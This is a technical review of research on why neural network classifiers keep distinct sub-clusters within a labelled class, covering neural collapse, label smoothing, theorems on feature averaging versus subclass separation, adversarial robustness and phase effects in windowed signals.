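where w_k is the probability that the model gives to species k. Each product μ_k μ_kᵀ responds only to the part of δ that lies along μ_k. If δ is perpendicular to every species vector, the whole expression is zero and the loss does not penalise it, just as the loss did not penalise colour in the example of the apples.

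The theorem shows that perpendicular variation can persist, but variation in a direction that does not affect the loss could also stay the same or fade. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove why the variants become more separable with scale.

With 952,000 species vectors in 768 dimensions, there may be no direction perpendicular to all of them. But only species to which the model gives a noticeable probability contribute much to the expression, so a young lion's representation can vary freely only in directions that do not make it resemble the species the model might confuse it with.

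Variants still separated when the researchers used only scientific names, without the rest of the biological classification, so the separation does not seem to require hierarchical labels. In a separate comparison, an ordinary softmax classifier for the same species did worse on every benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training with so many classes.

### Where in the network it appears

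Both of the studies that looked through whole networks found that within-class structure generally becomes clearer with depth. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used four measures:

- **Selectivity** takes a neuron's mean value for one subclass, subtracts its mean for the rest of the class, and divides by the sum of the two standard deviations. The researchers averaged this over the most selective neurons for each subclass and took the median over subclasses.
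- **Silhouette** applies the silhouette score to the subclasses of a class, using the angles between representations as distances.
- **Neuron variance** divides the standard deviation of a neuron's values within a class by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
- **Layer variance** does the same with the distances between pairs of images in a layer.

Selectivity and silhouette require known subclasses, whereas researchers can apply the variance measures to any dataset. Like NC1, however, the variance measures cannot distinguish one broad cloud from several sub-clusters.

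All four measures, averaged over 64 networks of the same depth, tended to rise from the early layers to the late ones. But the two variance measures fell sharply in the penultimate layer, while selectivity and silhouette did not.

The probable reason is that the variance measures, like NC1, compare the spread within a class with a spread that includes the distance between classes. This is also why NC1 can be tiny in a layer with obvious sub-clusters. In the earlier one-neuron example, the class means are at 10 and -10 and the sub-clusters are 0.2 apart, so neuron variance is about 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, while selectivity is 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 10. If the class means were at 1 and -1, neuron variance would be ten times higher, but selectivity would still be 10. Neural collapse therefore lowers the variance measures even if the arrangement inside each class remains.

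The layer where clusters best match subclasses also depends on the network. The match tended to peak at the end of the network in Nguyen and Kornblith's ResNet-50, but it peaked one layer before the penultimate layer in the VGG-16. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found no sub-clusters in the penultimate layer of a VGG network. The subclasses could have been distinct in a slightly earlier layer and then merged, although the two studies used different data.

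Unlike a ResNet-50, a standard VGG-16 has no normalisation layers, which keep activations within a common range. Nguyen and Kornblith added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a group of examples, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each example. Both improved the clusters in the middle of the network, batch normalisation more so. But batch normalisation did not raise the best score across layers, and only moved it to an earlier layer. Nguyen and Kornblith call the effect of normalisation "somewhat perplexing" and offer no explanation.

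### Vision transformers and other designs

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a vision transformer, which recovered the subclasses less well than the ResNet-50 and, on the shuffled classes, less well than the VGG-16 too. The transformer's accuracy was 81.3% with natural classes and 72.6% with shuffled classes, compared with 92.2% and 88.3% for the ResNet-50, although Nguyen and Kornblith describe the two networks as performing similarly. Transformers usually need more data than networks like the ResNet, and this dataset had fewer than 70,000 training images, so the transformer's weaker clusters may just reflect weaker training.

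A general limitation of transformers is unlikely, because the vision transformers BioCLIP 2 and DINOv3 both separate animals by age and sex.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) compared network designs on all of ImageNet. They trained hundreds of networks from scratch with between 2 and 64 very broad labels. To create most of the labels, they took the main axes of variation in an existing model's representations and split the images at the midpoint of each axis, so three axes gave eight classes. They compared the networks' representations of 1,854 kinds of object with people's judgements of which objects are alike.

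A network trained on eight classes grouped the objects into categories it was never given as labels, such as animals, food and vehicles. For 82% of the objects, its arrangement agreed with human judgements better than that of a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Broad labels also had this advantage in a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt (a newer relative of the ResNet), although each combination of design and labels had only one trained network.

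These results show that very broad labels can leave plenty of other structure in a representation, whatever the network's design. They are not direct evidence of sub-clusters, because Mehta and Bonner did not examine each class separately. The eight labels may also carry much of the distinction between animals, food and vehicles. Eight labels that the researchers defined by hand, based on whether a thing is natural, large and found outdoors, also agreed with human judgements better than the 1,000 classes did. Labels based on raw pixel values matched brain activity poorly, so broad labels alone are not enough.

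Nguyen and Kornblith found a related effect on new kinds of image. When clustering photographs of flowers, cars, pets and land seen from above, ResNet-50s trained on broad class labels usually did only slightly worse than ones trained on subclass labels. The exception was breeds of cat and dog, several of which were among the training subclasses.

### Does it go with better performance?

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer proposed that separating the parts of a class helps a network to generalise, meaning to perform well on new examples. They trained 528 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the broad classes of CIFAR-100, and varied eight settings:

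- learning rate
- the number of examples in each training step
- the method of updating the weights
- weight decay
- dropout, which switches off random neurons during training
- data augmentation, which shifts and flips the training images
- depth
- width

Most of the networks classified almost all of their training images correctly, so they differed mainly in how they handled new ones.

The researchers ranked the networks by each clustering measure and by generalisation, and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, -1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. They varied one setting at a time and averaged the results over the eight settings, so that no single setting could dominate.

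On the broad classes of CIFAR-100, the four clustering measures scored between 0.70 and 0.73. Four measures of sharpness, which capture how easily small changes to the weights raise the loss, scored between 0.37 and 0.47, although an earlier large study had found sharpness to be among the best predictors of generalisation. A coefficient of 0.7 means that the two rankings agree on 85% of pairs of networks, and 0.4 means that they agree on 70%.

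| Networks and data | Clustering measures | Sharpness measures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| ResNets, 100 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.68 |

For the VGG networks, the weakest clustering measure beat the strongest sharpness measure by only 0.02, although the paper describes the advantage over sharpness as large throughout. The second and third rows include only the variance measures because those tests had no subclass labels.

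These figures are correlations, even though the researchers chose the settings themselves. Each setting they changed, such as data augmentation or dropout, can affect clustering and generalisation separately. Switching data augmentation on or off gave a coefficient of 1 for all four clustering measures on the broad classes, so clustering and test performance always moved together. But augmentation makes it harder to memorise individual photographs, which could both improve test accuracy directly and produce more orderly representations. Varying one setting at a time does not remove this problem. To test for a causal link, an experiment would need to change the clustering itself and leave as much else as possible alone.

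The link was also weaker for some settings, with coefficients of 0.38 to 0.67 for weight decay and 0.31 to 0.69 for the number of examples per training step. Yang and colleagues had found that weight decay had no effect on sub-clusters in their synthetic data, so the role of weight decay remains unclear.

The selectivity of the single best neuron for each subclass predicted generalisation almost as well (0.69) as that of the best 30 (0.71), so much of the relevant structure may sit in a few neurons. In three networks that the researchers followed through training, the differences in clustering arose mostly early. The measures also jumped whenever training accuracy did. This suggests that learning the labels somehow drives the separation, but Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer leave the mechanism open.

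### Training choices that remove it

Label smoothing comes closer to a direct intervention. It is a common training technique that replaces the target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class with slightly less certain values:

smoothed target = (1 − α) × original target + α/K

With K = 10 classes and a smoothing amount of α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one. The loss is then lowest when, in every example, the correct class's score exceeds each other score by the same amount, log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With ordinary targets, a larger gap always lowers the loss, and the gaps can differ. For example, a photograph of an airplane that looks somewhat like a bird can have a smaller gap to "bird" than to "truck".

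Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined how label smoothing affects three image classifiers. They chose three classes at a time and plotted the penultimate-layer representations on the plane that passes through those classes' readout weights. Each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing, but with smoothing the training images formed tight clusters at equal distances from one another. The clusters were looser for images outside the training set.

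The tighter clusters had little effect on accuracy, which went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. This counts against the idea that a network needs broad variation within classes to generalise, at least in its last layer. These results do not refute Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, whose measures used neurons and layers throughout the network.

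Müller and colleagues also used 600 training images from two classes to estimate how much the difference between the two class scores reveals about which image produced it. The estimate rose at the start of training and then fell, especially with smoothing, and settled slightly above log 2. It would be exactly log 2 if every image in a class gave the same difference, so that the scores revealed only the label.

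The loss of information made distillation less effective. In distillation, a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", which contain useful detail, such as which handwritten 3s look a little like 8s. A teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors on handwritten digits than one trained with ordinary targets (0.59% versus 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% versus 0.74%). The ordinary teacher was also trained with dropout, so smoothing was not the only difference. On CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students trained directly with smoothed labels.

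All of this evidence concerns class scores, or directions defined by the readout weights. In the example of the apples, smoothing would fix the first coordinate, which determines the score, but would not constrain the second, which encodes colour. Smoothing may therefore remove the within-class information that affects the scores and leave other information in the layer. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports tighter classes in t-SNE plots of FashionMNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing. This agrees with the earlier result, but a t-SNE plot cannot show whether small sub-clusters remain inside each class.

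Nguyen and Kornblith found a seemingly opposite effect in networks trained on all of ImageNet, where label smoothing and dropout could improve the clustering of images from other datasets, particularly breeds of cat and dog. But their test measured separation between classes, not structure that the labels omit. Of the 37 breeds, 25 were also ImageNet classes, so grouping each ImageNet class more tightly would help to separate those breeds.

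Squared-error loss also seems to reduce within-class structure. In Nguyen and Kornblith's ResNet-50, squared error and cross-entropy produced similar subclass clusters through most of the network, but the clusters in the last layers were much weaker with squared error. Squared error, like label smoothing, gives every example in a class the same finite target scores, which may be why both reduce within-class structure in the last layers. The comparison is flawed, however, because the squared-error networks also used a learning rate 100 times lower.

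### Language models

Most of these experiments used photographs, but Müller and colleagues also studied a network that translates English into German. The network chooses each piece of a word from about 30,000 options, which is a form of classification. Label smoothing made its clusters tighter too, although the researchers did not look for subclasses within them.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) is more relevant to the question. It examines language models' hidden representations of 36,308 short texts, which people had labelled with 28 emotions. These emotions are grouped into seven families and four sentiment classes. Clusters in the representations matched the broad groups better than the 28 emotions, though linear probes could recover much of the finer detail. But nobody had trained these models to give only the broad labels, so we can't tell from this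 result whether such training preserves or removes the finer distinctions. A direct test would be to train a language model on only the four sentiment classes and then look for the 28 emotions within those classes.

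## Why would a network keep apart what it is told to merge?

A classifier can merge two subclasses or keep them apart without changing any of its answers. Suppose one class has two subclasses, centred at (10, 0) and (0, 10) in the input. The hidden layer has two neurons, and the readout adds their values. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

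If both neurons have weights (0.5, 0.5), each computes 5 for either subclass. Both subclasses then have the representation (5, 5), so the layer has merged them. If the neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the representations are (10, 0) and (0, 10), as far apart as the inputs were. The output is 10 in every case, so both networks fit the labels equally well.

The networks do differ away from the two centres. The merged network's output is the sum of the two coordinates, so the shortest shift from (10, 0) that brings it to zero is about 7.1, to (5, -5). The same shift leaves the separated network with an output of 5, because ReLU turns the -5 into zero. The shortest shift that brings its output to zero is 10, to (0, 0). Without ReLU, the two networks would compute the same function, and a shift of 7.1 would be enough for both.

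### Structure that training never removes

The simplest explanation for sub-clusters is that the input already contains them and training does not remove them. Suppose the two neurons start with weights (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). The subclasses then have the representations (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are 2.8 apart. Both produce an output of 4, so their prediction errors are equal. If they are also equally common, each training step adds the same amount to both weights of a neuron. Once training has added 0.5 to every weight, the representations are (8, 6) and (6, 8). The output has risen from 4 to 14, but the subclasses are still 2.8 apart.

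If the starting weights are 100 times smaller, the same training produces (5.03, 5.01) and (5.01, 5.03). The subclasses are only 0.028 apart, but they are still easy to separate if the examples within each one vary by much less than that. In this toy case, only weight decay reduces the gap. It shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and the loss restores only the part that affects the output.

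Inheritance from the input fits the finding that dissimilar subclasses separate more clearly, since their inputs are further apart to begin with. But it cannot explain all of the structure, because some subclasses move apart during training. In Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's experiments, for example, one neuron's values for rockets moved away from its values for other vehicles.

### How a neuron comes to prefer one subclass

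A neuron can develop a preference if its strongest responses also grow fastest. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied a family of activation functions in which this depends on a single number, p:

neuron's value = max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

Here w is the neuron's list of weights, x is the input and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. Early in training, when the weights are still small, a neuron that counts towards the class turns in the direction of

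Σ y p cos(x, w)^(p−1) x

The sum runs over the examples that activate the neuron, y is 1 for its own class and -1 for the other, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights.

Suppose a neuron points towards (0.8, 0.6), and the two subclass centres are scaled to (1, 0) and (0, 1). With p = 1, the push is (1, 1), so the neuron turns towards the average of the subclasses. With p = 2, the push is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which is the neuron's own direction, so it doesn't turn. With p = 3, the push is 3 × (0.64, 0.36) = (1.92, 1.08), which leans further towards the first subclass than the neuron does, so the neuron turns towards that subclass. The gap between the strongest response and the weaker ones therefore narrows when p is below 2 and widens when p is above 2.

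Min and Vidal proved part of this for a training set containing only the subclass centres. Early in training, a neuron close to the class average turns further towards it if p = 1 and away from it if p is at least 3. They also simulated full training runs of a 2,000-neuron network on noisy 1,000-dimensional data with ten subclasses, six in one class and four in the other. With p = 1, the influential neurons each ended up pointing at one of the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed at individual subclass centres and together covered all ten.

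### Two theorems with opposite conclusions

Two theorems about very similar data seem to conflict over whether subclasses separate. In both, each subclass is a bell-shaped cloud of points, the centres lie in perpendicular directions from the origin and at equal distances from it, and the network has one hidden layer and a fixed readout.

Yang and colleagues consider four clouds of examples, two subclasses for each label. They prove that gradient descent brings two examples from the same subclass much closer together in the hidden layer than two examples from different subclasses with the same label. Their activation function is z³/3 for z between -1 and 1 and linear beyond that, so near zero it behaves like the case p = 3.

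The proof follows a neuron's response ζ to the centre of one subclass in the positive class. At each step it changes by about

Δζ ≈ (ητ²/8) ζ²

where η is the learning rate and τ is the centre's distance from the origin. This means that 1/ζ falls at a constant rate. Suppose a neuron starts with a response of 0.1 to one subclass and 0.05 to the other, so that 1/ζ is 10 and 20. After both have fallen by 8, the responses are 0.5 and 0.083, so one is now six times the other instead of twice. A response that starts at -0.05 rises only to -0.036 and stays negative. About a quarter of the neurons start out positive on the first subclass and negative on the second, and these keep the two apart. The response to any one example's noise grows much more slowly, because no other example shares that noise.

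The theorem describes a limit, and with the paper's sample values, the constants in the proof require inputs with more than 10^90 dimensions. The paper's experiments with eight clouds are better evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that ReLU neurons merge subclasses. In their setting there are k subclasses, divided fairly evenly between two classes. After enough training, the weights of every neuron that counts towards a class are close to

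w ≈ λ Σ_j μ_j / ‖μ_j‖²

where μ_j is the centre of subclass j, the sum covers the subclasses of that class, and λ is a number that grows during training. Every such neuron responds to each subclass with a value of about λ, just as the two neurons with weights (0.5, 0.5) responded equally to both. The paper's name for this outcome is feature averaging.

The paper's simulation illustrates how averaging begins. It used 1,000 examples of ten subclasses in 3,072 dimensions, five neurons per class, a learning rate of 0.001 and starting weights of around 0.00001. A neuron's initial response to an example is about 0.0008, positive or negative at random. The noise in an example is about as long as its subclass centre, so each neuron initially fires for some examples of nearly every subclass. The first training step typically adds about 0.015 to its response to each subclass in its class, far more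 than the random initial response. Li and colleagues prove that from then on every neuron fires for all the training examples in its class. They also prove that the examples' errors stay nearly equal, so all the subclasses keep contributing about equally to each neuron's weight updates.

| | Theorem on separation | Theorem on averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Cubic near zero | ReLU |
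| Starting weights | Small, but with a lower limit | Very small |
| Loss | Unhinged | Logistic |
| Length of noise | Less than the centre's distance from the origin | About equal to it |
| Training examples | Fewer than the cube root of the number of input dimensions | At least of order k⁷ |
| Part of training covered | Early, while responses are small | From fairly early until very late |

#### Which difference matters?

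The activation function is the best-supported cause. Min and Vidal's theorem varies only the activation function, but it covers only the early phase of training. They conjectured that the preference lasts until the end of training. Li and colleagues later proved the half of the conjecture about ReLU, with the readout fixed. Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, showing that networks with p above 2 learn the individual subclass centres from the class labels alone. But these two proofs also differ in the loss, the amount of noise and whether the readout is trainable, so the evidence that the activation function alone makes the difference over a complete training run comes from simulations.

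The role of the starting weights is a well-supported conjecture. Li and colleagues varied them from 0.00001 to 0.001 and concluded that averaging requires small ones. At 0.001, a neuron's initial response would be about 0.08, five times what the first training step adds, so the random start would no longer be negligible. They also found that averaging needs a small learning rate, and that it still occurred when they raised the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000. None of these proofs shows that larger starting weights make a ReLU network separate subclasses.

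The loss probably explains little of the early difference. The unhinged loss is -yf/2, where y is the label (±1) and f is the network's output, so its gradient with respect to f always has magnitude 1/2. The logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy, has the same gradient when the output is zero. Later in training, its gradient shrinks on examples that the network already classifies correctly, while the gradient of the unhinged loss stays the same size. The separation proof ends before this matters, so it does not show that sub-clusters survive the late phase in which neural collapse occurs.

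The effect of noise is harder to judge. Li and colleagues found averaging with noise at both half and twice the strength used in their main simulation, but no proof isolates the effect of noise.

The theorems also measure different things, and one network could satisfy both conclusions. Averaging means that a neuron responds almost equally to every subclass, whereas separation depends on how large the gap between subclasses is relative to the spread within them. In the simulation with 3,072 dimensions, a perfectly averaging neuron's responses to new examples from one subclass would have a standard deviation of only about 4% of their mean. If its mean response to another subclass were 20% higher, the two means would be about five standard deviations apart. The averaging theorem implies that such differences vanish in the limit, but the noise may vanish faster. This may be why ResNet-18, which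 is built from ReLU neurons, could collapse by the usual measure and still separate airplanes from dogs.

### What averaging does to robustness

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is robust if only large changes can do this. Averaging makes a network less robust as the number of subclasses, k, grows, because an attack can shift the input slightly against every subclass direction and the effects add up. Changing the merged network's answer took a shift of 7.1 with two subclasses at distance 10, but with 100 subclasses a shift of 10/√100 = 1 would be enough. Li and colleagues prove that an averaging network fails under shifts about √k times smaller than the best network for the same data can withstand.

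Separating the subclasses is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the opposite class has four subclasses, each at distance 10 along its own axis, and each with a ReLU neuron whose value the readout subtracts. An attacker who starts at (10, 0) can raise all four neurons slightly while lowering the first coordinate. The shortest successful shift is 10/√5, or about 4.5, only slightly longer than the 4.1 that a fully merged network would require.

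Cubing each neuron's value solves the problem because small inputs then contribute almost nothing. Raising all four opposing coordinates to 2.5 subtracts only 4 × 2.5³ = 62.5 from an output of 1,000. The smallest successful attack is now a shift of 7.1, halfway to a single opposing centre. Min and Vidal prove that no classifier can reliably withstand a longer shift on data of this kind. A ReLU network could get similar protection from suitable bias terms, constants that stop a neuron from firing until its input is large enough, but training with gradient descent does not produce them.

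Larger starting weights would probably not help either. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that on nearly orthogonal data, two-layer ReLU networks become non-robust from any starting point if training drives the loss to zero. In simulations with 20 subclasses, Min and Vidal found the same weakness in a four-layer ReLU network and in one with tanh. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so it behaves like p = 1 there.

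Subclass labels do prevent averaging. Li and colleagues prove that when a similar network is trained to predict the subclass, each neuron aligns with one subclass centre. Adding up the subclass probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. Gradient descent finds this arrangement even though the labels don't strictly require it. In the two-neuron example, weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) give outputs of (20, 10) and (10, 20), so the larger output always identifies the right subclass, even though each neuron responds to both. The paper shows that such a mixed network can also reach near-perfect accuracy without being robust.

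The evidence from real images is weaker. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to tell odd handwritten digits from even, and to divide CIFAR-10 into two halves. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained on two. This fits the theory, but ten labels also carry more information than two. Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer on the odd-even task and found that higher values of p improved robustness. The representations also varied in more directions, but the neurons did not learn individual digits, so something other than clean separation of subclasses must explain the improvement.

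### Winner-take-most learning

ReLU neurons can specialise too. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) built a dataset from 30 patterns grouped into two classes. Each pattern sets five of an input's 500 entries to 1 and the rest to 0. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every entry. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons until it classified every training example correctly.

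The researchers examined the neurons with the most influence on the output and tracked each one's average response to every pattern before ReLU. In each neuron, the patterns of one class split up, as high responses rose further and low responses fell. Patterns with the same label could end up further apart than patterns with different labels. Different neurons responded most strongly to different patterns, depending on their random starting weights, so together they divided up the class.

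The falling responses are surprising, because the loss on those examples would decrease if the neuron responded to them more strongly. Peiffer and colleagues suggest the following explanation:

1. As training proceeds, the network classifies most examples correctly, and a growing share of the loss comes from difficult ones, whose noise makes them resemble the other class.
2. From about the sixth epoch, the difficult examples dominate the gradient and can push other examples the wrong way.
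3. An example that does not activate a ReLU neuron contributes nothing to the gradient of that neuron's weights. A pattern with a high average response has many active examples that reinforce one another, so it withstands the push.
4. A pattern with a low response has few active examples. It loses ground, which deactivates still more of them.
5. Other neurons, in which that pattern is a winner, make up for the loss.

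Three ablations support parts of this account. The researchers separately removed ReLU, reduced the hidden layer to a single neuron, and trained on less noisy data. In each case the neurons separated the two classes but no longer distinguished the patterns within them, and accuracy was only about 80%.

A rough calculation suggests why accuracy was so low. Without ReLU, the network can only add up the entries for one class's patterns and subtract those for the other's. If no patterns overlap, this involves 150 entries. The pattern present contributes 5 to the total, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150, or about 4.9, so the answer is right about 85% of the time. If a network checks each pattern separately, the noise in each check has a standard deviation of only 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9, and the network would almost never be wrong. A single ReLU neuron has much the same limitation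 as a network without ReLU. With cleaner training data, the combined sum classifies the training examples well, so it probably fails only when the test data are noisier.

Averaging therefore hurts accuracy on this dataset, whereas in the setting of Li and colleagues it has almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary inputs. This may partly explain why ReLU neurons specialised here but averaged there. But the starting weights were also much larger here, and the researchers used Layca, a less common training method from earlier work by two of them. No experiment has separated these influences. The account of difficult examples is also an unproven intuition, and the ablations changed what the network could compute as well as how it clustered the patterns.

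### When one neuron cannot serve the whole class

Averaging has been possible in every case so far, even where it had drawbacks, but whether it is possible depends on the angle between subclasses. At one extreme, all the examples of a class point in broadly the same direction, and away from the other class. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) proves that training a two-layer ReLU network on such data leads to neural collapse. In the two theorems above, the subclasses are at right angles, and the outcome depends on the details of training. At the other extreme, the subclasses point in opposite directions.

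The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or") data, in which one class has subclasses at (10, 0) and (-10, 0) and the other has clusters at (0, 10) and (0, -10). Both classes average to (0, 0), so a neuron whose weights were the average of its class would have all-zero weights.

No single neuron can respond more strongly to both clusters of one class than to both clusters of the other. The weighted sums for (10, 0) and (-10, 0) are equally far above and below the neuron's bias term, so at least one of them is no larger than the bias. Similarly, at least one of the sums for (0, 10) and (0, -10) is no smaller than the bias. With ReLU or any other activation function that never decreases, the neuron therefore responds at least as strongly to that second cluster as to the first, and the same argument works with the classes swapped.

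Two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (-1, 0) solve the problem. They give (10, 0) for one cluster and (0, 10) for the other, the same representations as in the separated network, and the summed output is again 10. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no bias terms, the two clusters must have different representations, because opposite inputs cannot activate the same neuron. With bias terms, the network could merge the clusters in one of the two classes by representing them with all zeros, but it could not merge the clusters in both. In a deeper network, the next layer could add the two values and merge the clusters again, so a split in an early layer might not reach the penultimate layer.

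Xu, Wang and Frei (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on XOR data with some labels deliberately flipped. They proved that after one training step, the network is effectively a linear classifier, which fits the training examples but is close to guessing on new ones. It learns features that work on new data only later in training.

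The task also matters when networks predict a number instead of a class. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026), all the neurons developed similarly when the target was one of the inputs. With a different target, about 500 neurons diverged from the rest, and the loss fell earlier than a model without such specialisation predicted.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, measured specialisation on a larger scale. Their data had 60 inputs and 25 clusters, and in each cluster the target depended on a different input. They trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to predict the target, without giving them cluster labels. They counted a neuron as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely towards one cluster's centre and the input that mattered there. They then checked whether more than half of its activity,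 measured by squared activations, came from that cluster.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Mostly active for one cluster (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 |

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums. ReLU has the lowest percentage of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 610 compared with 335 for GELU. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, essentially none of the neurons counted as specialised.

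These clusters are only partly "unintended". Nobody labelled them, but the network had to tell them apart to predict the target well. The same may be true of image classes that combine parrots with armchairs.

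## When do timing and signal phase split a class?

A recording from a heart monitor or a microphone is usually much longer than the input a classifier accepts, so people cut it into short windows of equal length. If the signal repeats, two windows from the same recording may differ only in signal phase, the point in the cycle where they begin. Labels rarely record phase, so it can create subclasses that the designers never thought of.

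The evidence that phase splits a class is only indirect. Simple arithmetic shows how it could, and trained networks do respond to phase. But no published experiment appears to have trained a classifier on labels that ignore phase and then cut the windows differently to show that phase produces sub-clusters in a hidden layer.

### Windows of one wave form a ring

Take a sine wave that repeats every 20 samples, and cut windows of 20 samples from it. A window that starts s samples into the cycle has phase φ = 2πs/20, and its 20 values are

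window = sin φ · c + cos φ · d

where c lists the values of a cosine wave over one cycle and d those of a sine wave. These two lists are perpendicular vectors of length √10, or about 3.16. Every window is therefore a point on a circle of radius 3.16, which lies in a flat plane inside the 20-dimensional input space.

Perea and Harer (2013), in *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, showed that windows of any length generally trace an ellipse, which is roundest when the window spans about one period. With five-sample windows, the ellipse for this wave is about twice as long as it is wide.

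A heartbeat is not a sine wave, but any signal that repeats exactly traces a closed loop in the same way. *Capturing Cardiac Cyclicity through Phase-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines the phase of a heart recording from its R-peaks, the tall spikes that occur once per beat:

φ(t) = 2π (t − R_i) / (R_{i+1} − R_i)

R_i is the time of the last spike before t, and R_{i+1} is the time of the next one. If spikes occur 0.8 seconds apart, a window that starts 0.2 seconds after a spike has a phase of π/2, a quarter of a cycle.

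The windows may be spread unevenly around the loop. Suppose a signal is flat except for a two-sample pulse that repeats every 20 samples, and each window is five samples long. Of the 20 possible starting points, 14 give a window that misses the pulse. Those 14 windows are identical, so they form a dense clump even though their phases are evenly spaced.

Loops of this kind can also appear inside a trained network. *Periodic Neural Mapping for Unsteady Rotor-Blade Pressure and Aeroelastic Load Prediction* (2026) describes a network that learned to compress and reconstruct the changing air pressure on a rotor blade. Its training did not include the time of each example, but a t-SNE plot of its internal representations shows a loop, with consecutive moments next to each other. This network is not a classifier, and the loop is continuous, with no separate clusters.

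### How cutting the data can create clusters

Cutting a recording at regular intervals can turn the ring into clusters. If windows of the 20-sample wave start every 10 samples, only two phases occur, half a cycle apart, and each window is the exact negative of the next. If windows start every 7 samples, all 20 phases occur. In general, the number of phases is the period divided by the greatest common divisor of the period and the step.

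Real recordings contain noise, which blurs neighbouring phases together. The table assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every sample.

| A window starts every | Number of phases | Distance between neighbouring phases | Distance in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 samples | 4 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 8 samples | 5 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 7 samples | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

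With a step of 10, the windows form two compact clusters on opposite sides of the circle, while with a step of 7, neighbouring phases overlap and the windows spread all the way around it. The signal and its label are the same in both cases, so the two clusters come entirely from how the data was cut into windows.

Such clusters are fragile if the period is not a whole number of samples. With a period of 20.1 samples and a step of 10, the starting phase slips by about 1.8 degrees every two windows. After about 200 windows, the two clusters have spread into a full ring. For clusters to last, something must tie the window starts to the cycle. For example, one clinic might start every window at an R-peak and another halfway between R-peaks. Their combined data would have two starting phases, and the phase would also identify the clinic.

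K-means returns clusters even when the windows are spread around the whole ring with no gaps. In *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) joined 30 artificial signals end to end. The signals had three different shapes, and each was 128 samples long. They ran k-means with k = 3 on every window of 128 samples. The three cluster centres were nearly perfect sine waves, although none of the original signals looked like one.

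The ring also explains this result. The strongest repeating component of the joined signal had a period of 128 samples, so the windows were roughly shifted copies of one cycle. Rotating all three centres around the ring by the same angle would therefore leave the fit about equally good. Alexeev and colleagues describe clustering nearly symmetric data as "meaningless."

Windows much shorter than the changes in a signal tend to cluster by the signal's level instead. The same researchers clustered 100-day windows of Apple's share price over 42 years, on a logarithmic scale, and got ten nearly flat cluster centres. These centres showed how high the price was but almost nothing about how it moved.

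### How a network can keep or remove phase

Suppose a neuron's weights are equal to the window with phase φ₀. Its weighted sum for a window with phase φ is

10 cos(φ − φ₀)

The weighted sum is 10 at the matching phase, zero a quarter of a cycle away, and -10 at the opposite phase. Its average over all phases is zero for any set of weights. A linear classifier therefore can't reliably detect a wave that can start anywhere in its cycle.

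With ReLU, the neuron responds to half the phases and outputs zero for the rest. Two windows half a cycle apart are negatives of each other, like the two clusters of one class in the XOR data. If the other class is a wave of a different frequency, also cut at two opposite phases, the problem is exactly XOR, so one layer of ReLU neurons without bias terms must again use different neurons for the two phases.

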